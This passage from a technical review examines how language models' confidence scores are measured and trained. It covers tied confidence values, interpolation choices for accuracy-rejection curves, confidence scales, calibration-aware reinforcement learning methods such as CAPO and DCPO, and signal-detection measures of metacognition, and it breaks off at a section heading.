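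The head beat the untrained baselines partly because it was trained on graded answers from the same datasets. Gemma 2 2B is also a weak judge by current standards, so the low AUROCs of its judgments and its verbalised confidence are weak evidence of what a frontier model would achieve. On the TruthfulQA questions, the judge had an AUROC of 0.66 and the head 0.62, but with only 164 answers the difference could easily be due to chance. Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement among samples because it requires generating several answers to every question.

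## Tied confidence values: when a model uses only eight numbers

A threshold can only separate answers that have different confidence, so a model that uses few confidence values gives a selective system few thresholds to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open model, to label movie reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The reviews were the 872 test sentences of SST-2, a standard dataset. The model used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its answers had a confidence of 95.

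### What ties cost

If a system rejects the least confident 23.6% of these labels, 97.9% of the rest are right. The next possible threshold rejects 39.7% and raises accuracy to 98.7%. An operator who requires 98% accuracy must therefore reject a further 16.1% of all labels, or about 140, of which only about 7 are wrong. The threshold after that, just above 95, would keep only the labels with a confidence of 98, which make up at most about a tenth of the total.

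Ties limit ordering even when the levels themselves are well ranked. Take 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 0.85 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Accuracy rises with confidence, so the RCE is 0. But of the 80 × 20 = 1,600 right-wrong pairs, 861 are in order, 201 are reversed and 538 are tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. A finer score that kept the three levels in order and ranked right answers above wrong ones within each level would raise the AUROC to 0.87. A strictly increasing rescaling can't do this because it leaves ties in place.

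### Stepwise and linear interpolation

The same 100 answers give an accuracy-rejection curve with very few points. Accuracy is 0.80 if the system rejects nothing, 0.83 if it rejects the answers with confidence 0.60, and 0.90 if it also rejects those with confidence 0.85. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything.

To compute the area under the curve, the analyst has to fill the gaps between these points. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy at its last value until the next threshold. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from one point to the next.

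| Share rejected | Stepwise accuracy | Linear accuracy | Mean of the linear stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.40 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.95 |
| **Area** | **0.87** | | **0.91** |

Linear interpolation adds points that no threshold can produce. On the straight line, rejecting 25% of the answers gives an accuracy of 0.87, but no threshold rejects 25%. The line is most misleading in its last stretch, where it rises from 0.90 to 1 as if the system could pick out better and better answers among the 60 tied at 0.95. This stretch accounts for 0.030 of the 0.042 difference between the two areas.

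A system could reject exactly 25% by choosing at random among tied answers, and its expected accuracy would be 0.86, slightly below the line. Beyond the last threshold, its expected accuracy would stay at 0.90, because rejecting tied answers at random doesn't change the expected accuracy of the rest. The total area would be 0.88, much closer to the stepwise value. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that random tie-breaking in one evaluation library comes close to linear interpolation, which is true between two thresholds but not beyond the last one.

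Linear interpolation can even give a high area to a confidence score that carries no information. If a model with overall accuracy a always states the same confidence, the line runs from a to 1 and the area is (1 + a)/2. For the 100 answers this is 0.90, whereas a finely spread random score would get about 0.80.

### How the choice reversed a ranking

Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier studies. A likely reason is that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has no dedicated function for this area, so researchers use its general area function, which joins points with straight lines.

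They compared five confidence scores for Qwen3-32B under both rules. The areas are averages over four classification datasets: SST-2, a version of it with five grades of sentiment, one on the relevance of products to search queries, and one on the topics of questions. "Two guesses" means the model states its two most likely labels with a probability for each. The last column gives the share of answers that have one of the score's five most common values.

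| Score | Linear | Stepwise | Rank | Share in top five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1 → 5 | 100% |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2 → 4 | 92% |
| Verbalised confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3 → 2 | 93% |
| Verbalised confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4 → 1 | 45% |
| Probability of the label's tokens | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5 → 3 | 0% |

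Agreement among four samples fell from first place to last under the stepwise calculation. Its values change in steps of a quarter, so it has the fewest thresholds and gains the most when linear interpolation adds thresholds that don't exist. A random score had an area of 0.652, roughly the model's average accuracy. At that accuracy, a constant confidence would have an area of 0.83 under linear interpolation, more than any of the five real scores. Ranking first under linear interpolation therefore doesn't show that agreement ordered the answers well. Its AUROC of 0.573, the lowest of the five, supports the stepwise result.

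The reversal also appeared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, for which agreement dropped from first to last among four scores. Smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret, because a prompt that asks for confidence can change the labels the model chooses, and because the area depends on accuracy as well as ordering.

Stepwise interpolation is not the better choice for every curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that it is already the default for AUROC, citing Muschelli's *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019). But Muschelli found that most statistical software uses linear interpolation, which gives half credit for ties. Only one of the commands he tried, in Stata, reported the stepwise area. In his example, a two-valued test flags 59% of the positive cases and clears 62% of the negative ones. Its AUROC is 0.60 with linear interpolation and 0.36 with stepwise.

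Muschelli prefers the stepwise version because straight lines include operating points that the test can't reach. That is a good reason not to read thresholds off the lines. But an area of 0.36 is a misleading summary of ordering for a test that does better than chance. The ROC curve also has no artificial end point to inflate the area, since accepting every answer means accepting all the right and all the wrong ones.

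### Weighting the digits by their probabilities

When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to compute an expected value:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9 in both sums. Suppose the model gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the units digit it gives 5 a probability of 0.7, 0 a probability of 0.2 and 8 a probability of 0.1. The first sum is 88 and the second 4.3, so the confidence is 92.3. If the model writes 95 for another answer but gives the 9 a probability of 0.95 and the 8 only 0.05, with the same units digits, the result is 93.8. The two answers are no longer tied.

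The formula treats the digits as independent, which they are not. The probabilities for the units digit were computed after the model wrote a 9, and they might have been different after an 8. An exact calculation would require running the model again for every possible tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable because the tens digit largely determines the result. In the first example the error is at most 0.9 points, too little to change the order of the two answers. The method also requires the model to write each digit as a separate token, and the two-digit formula cannot represent a confidence of 100.

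On the four datasets, the number of distinct values rose from 8–12 to 630–2,227. The stepwise area rose from 0.713 for plain verbalised confidence to 0.736, the highest of all the scores. Averaging four verbalised confidences reached 0.734, but it used 6.8 times as many tokens as asking for the label alone, while the digit method used 1.7 times as many.

The gain in ordering was smaller, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, below the 0.689 of the version with two guesses. AUROC is the better test of whether the digit probabilities add information, because splitting ties at random would leave it unchanged on average but could still raise the stepwise area. Much of the gain in area may therefore come from the extra thresholds alone.

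Extra thresholds are still useful. On SST-2, the digit method reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels, while plain verbalised confidence had to reject 39.7%. However, the 98% target exaggerates the digit method's advantage. At the lower threshold, plain verbalised confidence accepted about 14 wrong labels, and with one fewer it would have reached 98% by rejecting only 23.6%.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

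The digit method needs token probabilities, which many providers don't supply. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) did not expose them. The paper tested yes-or-no tasks in 25 combinations of model and dataset. In the median combination, verbalised confidence gave six levels at which to set a threshold, and 58% of the answers shared the most common level.

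When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried. They measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a score separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the area fell from 0.936 to 0.580, below the 0.62 or more that a random score would have reached. Adding random noise to the original scores didn't help either, leaving coverage unchanged in 17 of 18 combinations.

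A more compute-intensive approach is to ask the model ten sub-questions about each case and combine the replies with a logistic regression fitted on graded examples. This raised the median number of distinct confidence levels from 6 to 228, but it improved the area under the precision-recall curve in only 4 of the 25 combinations, compared with 9 for asking ten paraphrases of the original question. The gains were mostly for weaker models, and strong models often ranked cases worse than they did with a single stated confidence.

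Training can also make a model use more values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a fine-tuning stage for Qwen3-8B that precedes reinforcement learning. Each training answer gets a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's grade, 1 or 0. The training set has the same number of answers for each confidence value. On tasks unlike the training data, adding this stage raised the average number of distinct values from 18.6 to 94.5 and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71, both measured after reinforcement learning.

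Using more confidence values did not always improve the ordering. A model fine-tuned without the balanced training set used the equivalent of about 3 equally common values, compared with 30 for the balanced version. Before any reinforcement learning, the model with fewer values had a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.82 compared with 0.80.

### Changing the confidence scale

A scale with 101 numbers is much coarser in practice. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade 15,406 responses in several formats. Scores from 0 to 100 produced as many ties as 7 to 10 equally used levels would, and ratings from 1 to 5 produced as many as 3 to 4 levels would. With accept-or-reject verdicts, responses tied for the best score in more than three quarters of the prompts, so the best response had to be chosen at random from those tied. That format still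 had the highest Kendall's tau-b for two of the three models, because tau-b adjusts for ties that a selection system has to break. The study measured grades for responses rather than confidence values, but both cluster in the same way.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether a different scale improves verbalised confidence. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of the answers. Between 89% and 97% of the confidences were multiples of five.

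They then tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50, scales that started at 20, 40 or 60 and ended at 100, and irregular ranges such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38. The preference for round numbers persisted. On the scale from 0 to 73, at least 71% of each model's confidences were multiples of five. On the scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of the confidences fell clearly outside the permitted range.

To measure how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, Dai and Wang used meta-d′. It compares the shares of right and wrong answers whose confidence exceeds a cut-off, after converting both shares to positions on a normal curve. They divided it by d′, which is meant to capture performance on the task itself. The resulting M-ratio, averaged over the six models and an older Llama model, was highest for the scale from 0 to 20:

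| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the one from 0 to 100 for every model, and it spread the answers more evenly across its values. For GPT-5.2 on general knowledge, the spread was equivalent to using 7.2 values equally often, up from 2.8. Starting the scale at 60 lowered every model's M-ratio, because the confidences stayed close to 100 instead of spreading over the new range.

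The advantage of the scale from 0 to 20 may come partly from where the cut-offs fall. They were fixed at 0.9 and 0.95 of the range, but only a 10 exceeds 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 10, while both 19 and 20 exceed it on the scale from 0 to 20. AUROC would avoid this problem, but Dai and Wang report it only for the scale from 0 to 100.

Those AUROCs also conflict with the study's own figures on ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of these were right, compared with 78% of all its answers. About 65% of its wrong answers therefore had a confidence of 100, so no right answer could rank above them. Even if the model had ordered all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.64 on any of the three datasets. The reported average is 0.79, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, which makes the rest of the results less trustworthy.

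Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the 0 to 100 scale with a 0 to 9 scale and found almost no effect. The stepwise area for plain verbalised confidence went from 0.713 to 0.716 with Qwen3-32B and from 0.771 to 0.773 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SST-2, Qwen used seven values instead of eight.

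## Reinforcement learning on right answers: how ordering is lost and restored

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and ignores confidence. This training still changes the probabilities a model gives its answers, and so changes any confidence score computed from them. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues found that a model can become more accurate while its confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their method, CAPO, changes the training objective to prevent this.

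### How GRPO rewards answers

The algorithm they studied is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = (R_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Wang and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation because earlier work found that it biases the estimate. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

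The right answers in a group all get the same advantage, however confident the model was in each. The same is true of the wrong answers.

### Perplexity as a confidence score

Wang and colleagues measure confidence by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−mean log probability of the answer's tokens)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 1 / √(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.67. Perplexity is lowest, at 1, when every token has a probability of 1, so low perplexity means high confidence. Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long. The mean log probability gives the same ranking, with higher values for more confident answers, and the rest of the argument uses it as the score.

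### Ordering among answers to the same question

To measure ordering, Wang and colleagues compute an AUROC for each question, using only the answers to that question, and average it over questions. (Their printed formula also counts pairs in which both answers are right or both wrong, which would cap the measure at about 0.5. Since they report values of up to 0.79, they must have used only right-wrong pairs.)

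This within-question AUROC can be very different from one pooled across all questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5, because all ten answers to a question have the same score.

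Confidence can order answers perfectly within each question but not across questions. Suppose one question has a right answer with confidence 0.9 and a wrong one with 0.8, and another has a right answer with 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.1. The AUROC is 1 within each question but 0.75 when the answers are pooled, because the wrong answer at 0.8 ranks above the right answer at 0.2.

Pooled figures are a poor measure of how well confidence orders answers to the same question, because most right-wrong pairs come from different questions. Zhou and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, 99% of the right-wrong pairs were answers to different questions. One of their confidence scores, based on how far the most likely token leads the twentieth most likely, had a pooled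 AUROC of 0.80 but only 0.58 among pairs from the same question. The mean log probability of the most likely token, the score closest to perplexity, had a within-question AUROC that averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 across the five models.

Which AUROC matters depends on the decision. A system that refers some questions to a person has to compare confidence across questions. A system that samples several answers to one question and chooses among them needs confidence to be ordered correctly within that question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind of system in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They had nine models answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it.

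One of the four scores was the model's own verdict on its answer, 0 or 1. After temperature scaling, this score had the lowest ECE of the four, 0.005, but it ranked the right answer higher in only 52% of pairs of answers to the same question. Ten votes weighted by it were as accurate as about 11 unweighted votes. Another score, the probability the model gave to writing 1 as its verdict, had a higher ECE of 0.030 but ranked the right answer higher in 62% of pairs. Ten votes weighted by it were as accurate as about 19 unweighted votes.

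### Accuracy rose while ordering worsened

Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math on 20,000 mathematics problems. During GRPO training, accuracy rose but the within-question AUROC on AIME problems steadily fell. After training, the larger model's AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.54, barely better than chance. The AUROC also fell under GSPO, a related algorithm that works with whole answers instead of single tokens but computes advantages from rewards in the same way.

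The decline does not always occur. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and measured AUROC without restricting comparisons to answers to the same question. On five mathematics tests, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75 for confidence based on token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53 for verbalised confidence. (The paper prints 0.796 instead of 0.78, but its five values average 0.776.) But on three programming tests, the average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.77.

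### From GRPO to a linear pairwise objective

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts from the direction in which GRPO changes the model:

1. If one ignores the limits on large updates, the GRPO gradient is the sum over answers of (R_i − mean reward) × the gradient of the score s_i.
2. An answer's deviation from the mean is its average difference from the answers in the group. The sum can therefore be rewritten, up to a constant factor, as a sum over pairs of (R_i − R_j) × the gradient of (s_i − s_j).
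3. Pairs with equal rewards drop out. Each remaining pair contributes the gradient of its margin, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's.
4. GRPO therefore changes the model as if it were maximising the total margin. This objective is linear, so one very large margin can make up for several reversed pairs.

CONQORD's alignment reward has the same linear pairwise form, with stated confidence as the score.

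Suppose a group has two right answers and one wrong answer, and the wrong one has a score of 0:

| Scores of the right answers | Total margin | AUROC | Mean logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

(Mean log probabilities are never positive, but subtracting the same number from all three scores would leave the margins unchanged.) The first row has the higher total margin, although one of its right answers ranks below the wrong one. A model that moved from the second row to the first would improve on the linear objective while its ordering got worse.

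The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is lower for the second row, which has the better ordering. The loss approaches 0 as a margin grows, so widening an already large margin barely reduces it. For a strongly negative margin, the loss is about equal to the margin's absolute value.

### Which pairwise losses are consistent

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, call a pairwise loss consistent with AUROC if any sequence of scores whose loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the best possible AUROC. They prove that convex, differentiable losses are consistent if they never rise as the margin grows and are falling at a margin of 0. The logistic loss meets these conditions.

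The linear loss, which is minus the margin, is not consistent. Wang and colleagues show that if imperfectly ordered scores have a positive average margin, multiplying them by ever larger numbers lowers the loss without limit but never changes the AUROC. The linear loss meets all of Gao and Zhou's conditions as worded, so their theorem needs the further condition that the loss is bounded from below, which the linear loss is not.

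The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), has a minimum but is still inconsistent, because minimizing it can give tied scores to answers with different chances of being right. Suppose three equally common kinds of answer have a 50%, 60% and 75% chance of being right. The hinge loss is lowest when their scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the first two kinds tie. Raising the second score would either bring it within 1 of the third or, if the third rose too, put the third more than 1 above the first. Either change would add more to the loss than separating the first two kinds would remove. The margin loss in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* is a hinge loss, so it can produce such ties too.

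Consistency applies only as the loss approaches its minimum. Before then, a lower logistic loss can come with a worse ordering, although Wang and colleagues write that optimising the logistic objective is guaranteed to improve AUROC. If both margins in the example were 0.1, the mean loss would be 0.64 and the AUROC 1. If they changed to 5 and −0.1, the loss would fall to 0.38 and the AUROC to 0.5.

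Gao and Zhou also give a bound for cases where every answer is definitely right or definitely wrong. The AUROC then falls short of its best value by at most the excess logistic loss divided by ln 2. The bound is loose, since a mean loss of 0.31 guarantees an AUROC of only 0.55.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that GRPO is not guaranteed to improve ordering, but it does not prove that ordering will get worse. If a training step could change each answer's score separately, GRPO would raise the scores of all the right answers in a group by one amount and lower the scores of all the wrong ones by another, so no correctly ordered pair could be reversed.

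The decline must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out. One possible cause is that all answers depend on the same model weights, so making one answer more likely can also make similar wrong answers more likely. The theorem also treats the sampled answers as fixed, but the model draws new ones during training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy problems and concentrates probability on fewer answers, which lowers the perplexity of both right and wrong answers. Ma and colleagues' measurements fit this account. During GRPO training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. But a uniform rise in confidence would not change the order of the answers, so this account does not yet explain why some wrong answers gain more confidence than right ones.

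Further evidence comes from agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state at each step how likely it was to succeed. Before training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, entropy had fallen about sixfold, and confidence based on it had an AUROC of only 0.40 in one text-based environment and 0.43 in another. The agent's token probabilities now tended to be more concentrated in failed attempts than in successful ones.

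Hathidara's results also suggest that the mathematical form of a confidence reward may matter less than the theory implies. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, six rewards for stated confidence gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping confidence intervals. A reward based only on order reached 0.85 and the Brier score 0.86, while training without a confidence reward reached 0.56. These figures pool steps from all tasks, so they do not measure ordering among attempts at the same task.

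### How CAPO changes the training

CAPO replaces the linear objective with the logistic loss. The advantage of a right answer becomes

Σ σ((s_wrong − s_right) / τ)

where the sum runs over the wrong answers in its group and σ is the S-shaped function used in reward models. A wrong answer gets minus the corresponding sum over the right answers. The constant τ controls how sharply the weight depends on the margin. For the first row of the example, with τ = 1, the advantages are:

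| Answer | Score | GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 0.33 | 0.00005 |
| Right | −1 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.67 | −0.73 |

GRPO reinforces both right answers equally, while CAPO puts almost all its weight on the reversed pair. If all scores in a group are equal, CAPO's advantages are proportional to GRPO's, so CAPO can be seen as GRPO with more weight on misranked answers.

CAPO also uses a noise mask based on each answer's perplexity under the original model. The mask cancels updates for right answers with a perplexity above 2.5, which may be lucky guesses, and for wrong answers with a perplexity below 1.05, which may be sound reasoning with a small mistake. The thresholds are roughly quartiles, so the mask cancels about a quarter of the updates. Without the mask, accuracy stopped improving early or even fell.

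The mask partly conflicts with the method's aim, because confident wrong answers most need their confidence lowered. Masked answers still count in the comparisons for other answers, however. Adding the mask to GRPO without the logistic loss did not improve AUROC, so the mask alone cannot explain CAPO's results.

In practice the reweighting is probably much milder than in the example. Perplexities of 1.05 and 2.5 differ by only 0.87 in mean log probability. With τ = 0.5, the value used for the larger model, a pair that far apart has a weight of 0.15 if it is in order and 0.85 if it is reversed. Pairs with a smaller difference have weights nearer to 0.5.

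### What CAPO achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH 500, AMC 2023, Minerva and OlympiadBench. CAPO had a higher within-question AUROC than GRPO and GSPO on all six, and its accuracy was about the same or better. The gains on AIME 2025 were large, from 0.63 to 0.78 for the smaller model and from 0.54 to 0.79 for the larger one. These are absolute differences of 0.15 and 0.25 in AUROC, which Wang and colleagues describe as improvements of about 15% and 25%. They were measured on few questions, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and those that a model always or never solves have no right-wrong pairs.

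Three earlier methods meant to correct GRPO's overconfidence did less well. They improved AUROC only slightly or made it worse on some benchmarks, and one of them, SimKO, lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on AMC.

When the models could abstain, those trained with CAPO also gave more accurate answers than those trained with GRPO at the same coverage. The training objective does not guarantee this, because it compares only answers to the same question, while an abstention threshold has to work across questions. The result suggests that the improvement in ordering answers within a question carried over to ordering them across questions.

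The evidence on choosing among samples is weaker. The model answered each AIME problem 16 times, and the system chose the answer with the highest total confidence across those samples. The smaller model got 25.3% of the problems right after training with CAPO, compared with 20.3% after GRPO, and the larger model got 38.3%, compared with 33.3%. The two years of AIME have 60 problems in total, so a five-point lead is three problems, which could easily be due to chance.

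Even a real gain might not come from better ordering, because the vote totals also depend on how often the model gives each answer. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with four identical wrong answers scored 1 each and one right answer scored 2. The ordering is perfect, but the wrong answer wins 4 to 2. Wang and colleagues' results table does not include a plain majority vote, which would show how much the confidence scores added. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, with 256 answers to each question, weighting votes by a confidence score from the last 500 tokens raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7%.

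### ORCE: fixing the answer before training the confidence

CAPO computes its confidence score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so training that changes the confidence also changes how likely the model is to give that answer. ORCE, which Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoids this by holding the answer fixed while training the verbalised confidence.

Li and colleagues sample several completions from the model and use them to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. They then reward the model for stating higher confidence in answers with higher estimates. Ranking the confidences by these estimates, rather than by right-or-wrong grades, avoids scoring a lucky guess the same as a reliable answer.

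If the estimate were the model's success rate on a question, all answers to that question would have the same value, so training could improve the ordering only between answers to different questions. An estimate based on how often the model gives a particular answer could also distinguish between answers to the same question, but it would give high values to mistakes the model repeats.

Li and colleagues report that ORCE improved both calibration and the prediction of errors on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, while largely preserving accuracy.

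### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues also separate the answer from the confidence, but they do so to reduce calibration error. They argue that using a single objective for both accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. They prove that when the model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, the gradient that raises accuracy and the gradient that lowers calibration error point in partly opposite directions.

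Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, with a stated confidence of 0.9 for the right answer and 0.8 for the wrong one. Its mean confidence is 0.84, which is already too high. If training makes the right answer more common, the mean rises further. Changing how often the model gives each answer would lower the mean only if the wrong answer became more common.

However, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, although accuracy changes too. If the model becomes right 50% of the time, its mean confidence rises to 0.85, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.44 to 0.35. If each answer keeps its stated confidence, and probability shifts from wrong to right answers in proportion to their current shares, mean confidence can't rise faster than accuracy, so the gap can't widen. The conflict is therefore real for an objective that lowers confidence towards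 a fixed target, but greater accuracy doesn't have to worsen calibration.

An objective that depends only on order has no such conflict, because it never requires lower confidence overall. This may be why CAPO improved ordering without losing accuracy, even though it uses the same tokens for both.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The tokens of the first part are rewarded only for a right answer, and those of the second only for a confidence close to this target:

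target = λ × (share of right answers in the group) + (1 − λ) × (the answer's own grade)

The group's share is less noisy than a single grade, but it is the same for all answers to a question. The answer's own grade distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On AIME 2025, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.95 with the combined target, 0.84 with the group's share alone and 0.72 with the answer's own grade alone. After ordinary GRPO, the AUROC was 0.57.

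The reward is minus the absolute distance between the confidence and its target, which is not a proper scoring rule and can produce a good ordering on the wrong scale. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the model can't tell which of its own answers are right. On a question it gets right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the single confidence that maximizes expected reward is 0.8. On a question it gets right 40% of the time, the targets are 0.7 and 0.2, and the best confidence is 0.2. The easier question gets the higher confidence, but neither confidence matches the model's success rate on that question.

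DCPO nevertheless improved calibration in the experiments. On the five mathematics tests, it had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.13, compared with 57.4% and 0.37 for a GRPO model that stated its confidence. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.26. On the programming tests, DCPO's average AUROC was 0.85, close to the 0.84 of an earlier method that combines accuracy and the Brier score in one reward. DCPO was more accurate than that method, at 51% compared with 48%, so separating the two goals helped accuracy more than it helped ordering.

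### Better ordering of tasks or of attempts

A model can achieve a higher pooled AUROC, such as DCPO's, by getting better at recognising hard questions, even if it gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Hathidara tested this distinction in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agent attempted each task several times, and its confidence reward compared each stated confidence with the attempt's final outcome.

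Over the first three steps, four versions of this reward raised the pooled AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The AUROC among attempts at the same task started at 0.61 and ended between 0.59 and 0.66, which was not a statistically significant change from the untrained agent. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. The within-task comparison had little statistical power because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training.

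In TextWorld, another text-based environment, the AUROC among attempts at the same task did rise, by 0.07 over the first three steps (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). Hathidara concludes that improving this kind of ordering requires training signals that contrast attempts at the same task, as CAPO's pairwise comparisons do for answers to the same question.

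## Signal detection: how accuracy and grading errors distort measured ordering

A model can have a higher AUROC than another without being any better at judging its own answers, because AUROC also depends on how often the model is right and whether the grader labeled its answers correctly. Psychologists encountered the problem with accuracy when they studied people's confidence, and some researchers now apply the psychologists' methods to language models.

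In a typical experiment, a person answers a question and then rates how sure they are. First-order ("type 1") performance is how well they answer. Second-order ("type 2") sensitivity, which AUROC measures, is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish this sensitivity from bias, which is a general tendency to give high or low ratings, and from efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what first-order performance allows.

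Cruder measures than AUROC mix all of these together. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of the questions right and said it knew the answers to 96%. Its self-assessments matched its results 91% of the time, the best of three commercial models, but a model with the same accuracy that always answered "yes" would have matched 93% of the time. Gemini answered "yes" for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, so its self-assessments carried little information about which answers were right.

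### Why accuracy affects second-order sensitivity

Someone who guesses on every question is right only by luck, so self-knowledge can't help them identify their right answers. Signal detection theory extends this argument to people who do better than chance.

Suppose an observer has to label sentences as positive or negative. Each sentence produces a single number, the evidence, which varies randomly around one mean for positive sentences and a lower mean for negative ones. The observer answers "positive" if the evidence is above a cut-off. First-order performance is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, called d′:

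d′ = z(share of positive sentences labeled positive) − z(share of negative sentences labeled positive)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If the shares are 84% and 16%, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence is from the cut-off. With the cut-off halfway between the means and equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the model gives

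AUROC = [Φ(d′/√2) − a²] / [2a(1 − a)]

where Φ is the reverse of z and a = Φ(d′/2) is the observer's accuracy.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four observers use their evidence perfectly, yet their AUROCs range from 0.50 to 0.90. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 on an easy task may therefore be ignoring some of its evidence, while a model with an AUROC of 0.66 on a hard task may be using all of it.

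### Meta-d′ in two-choice tasks

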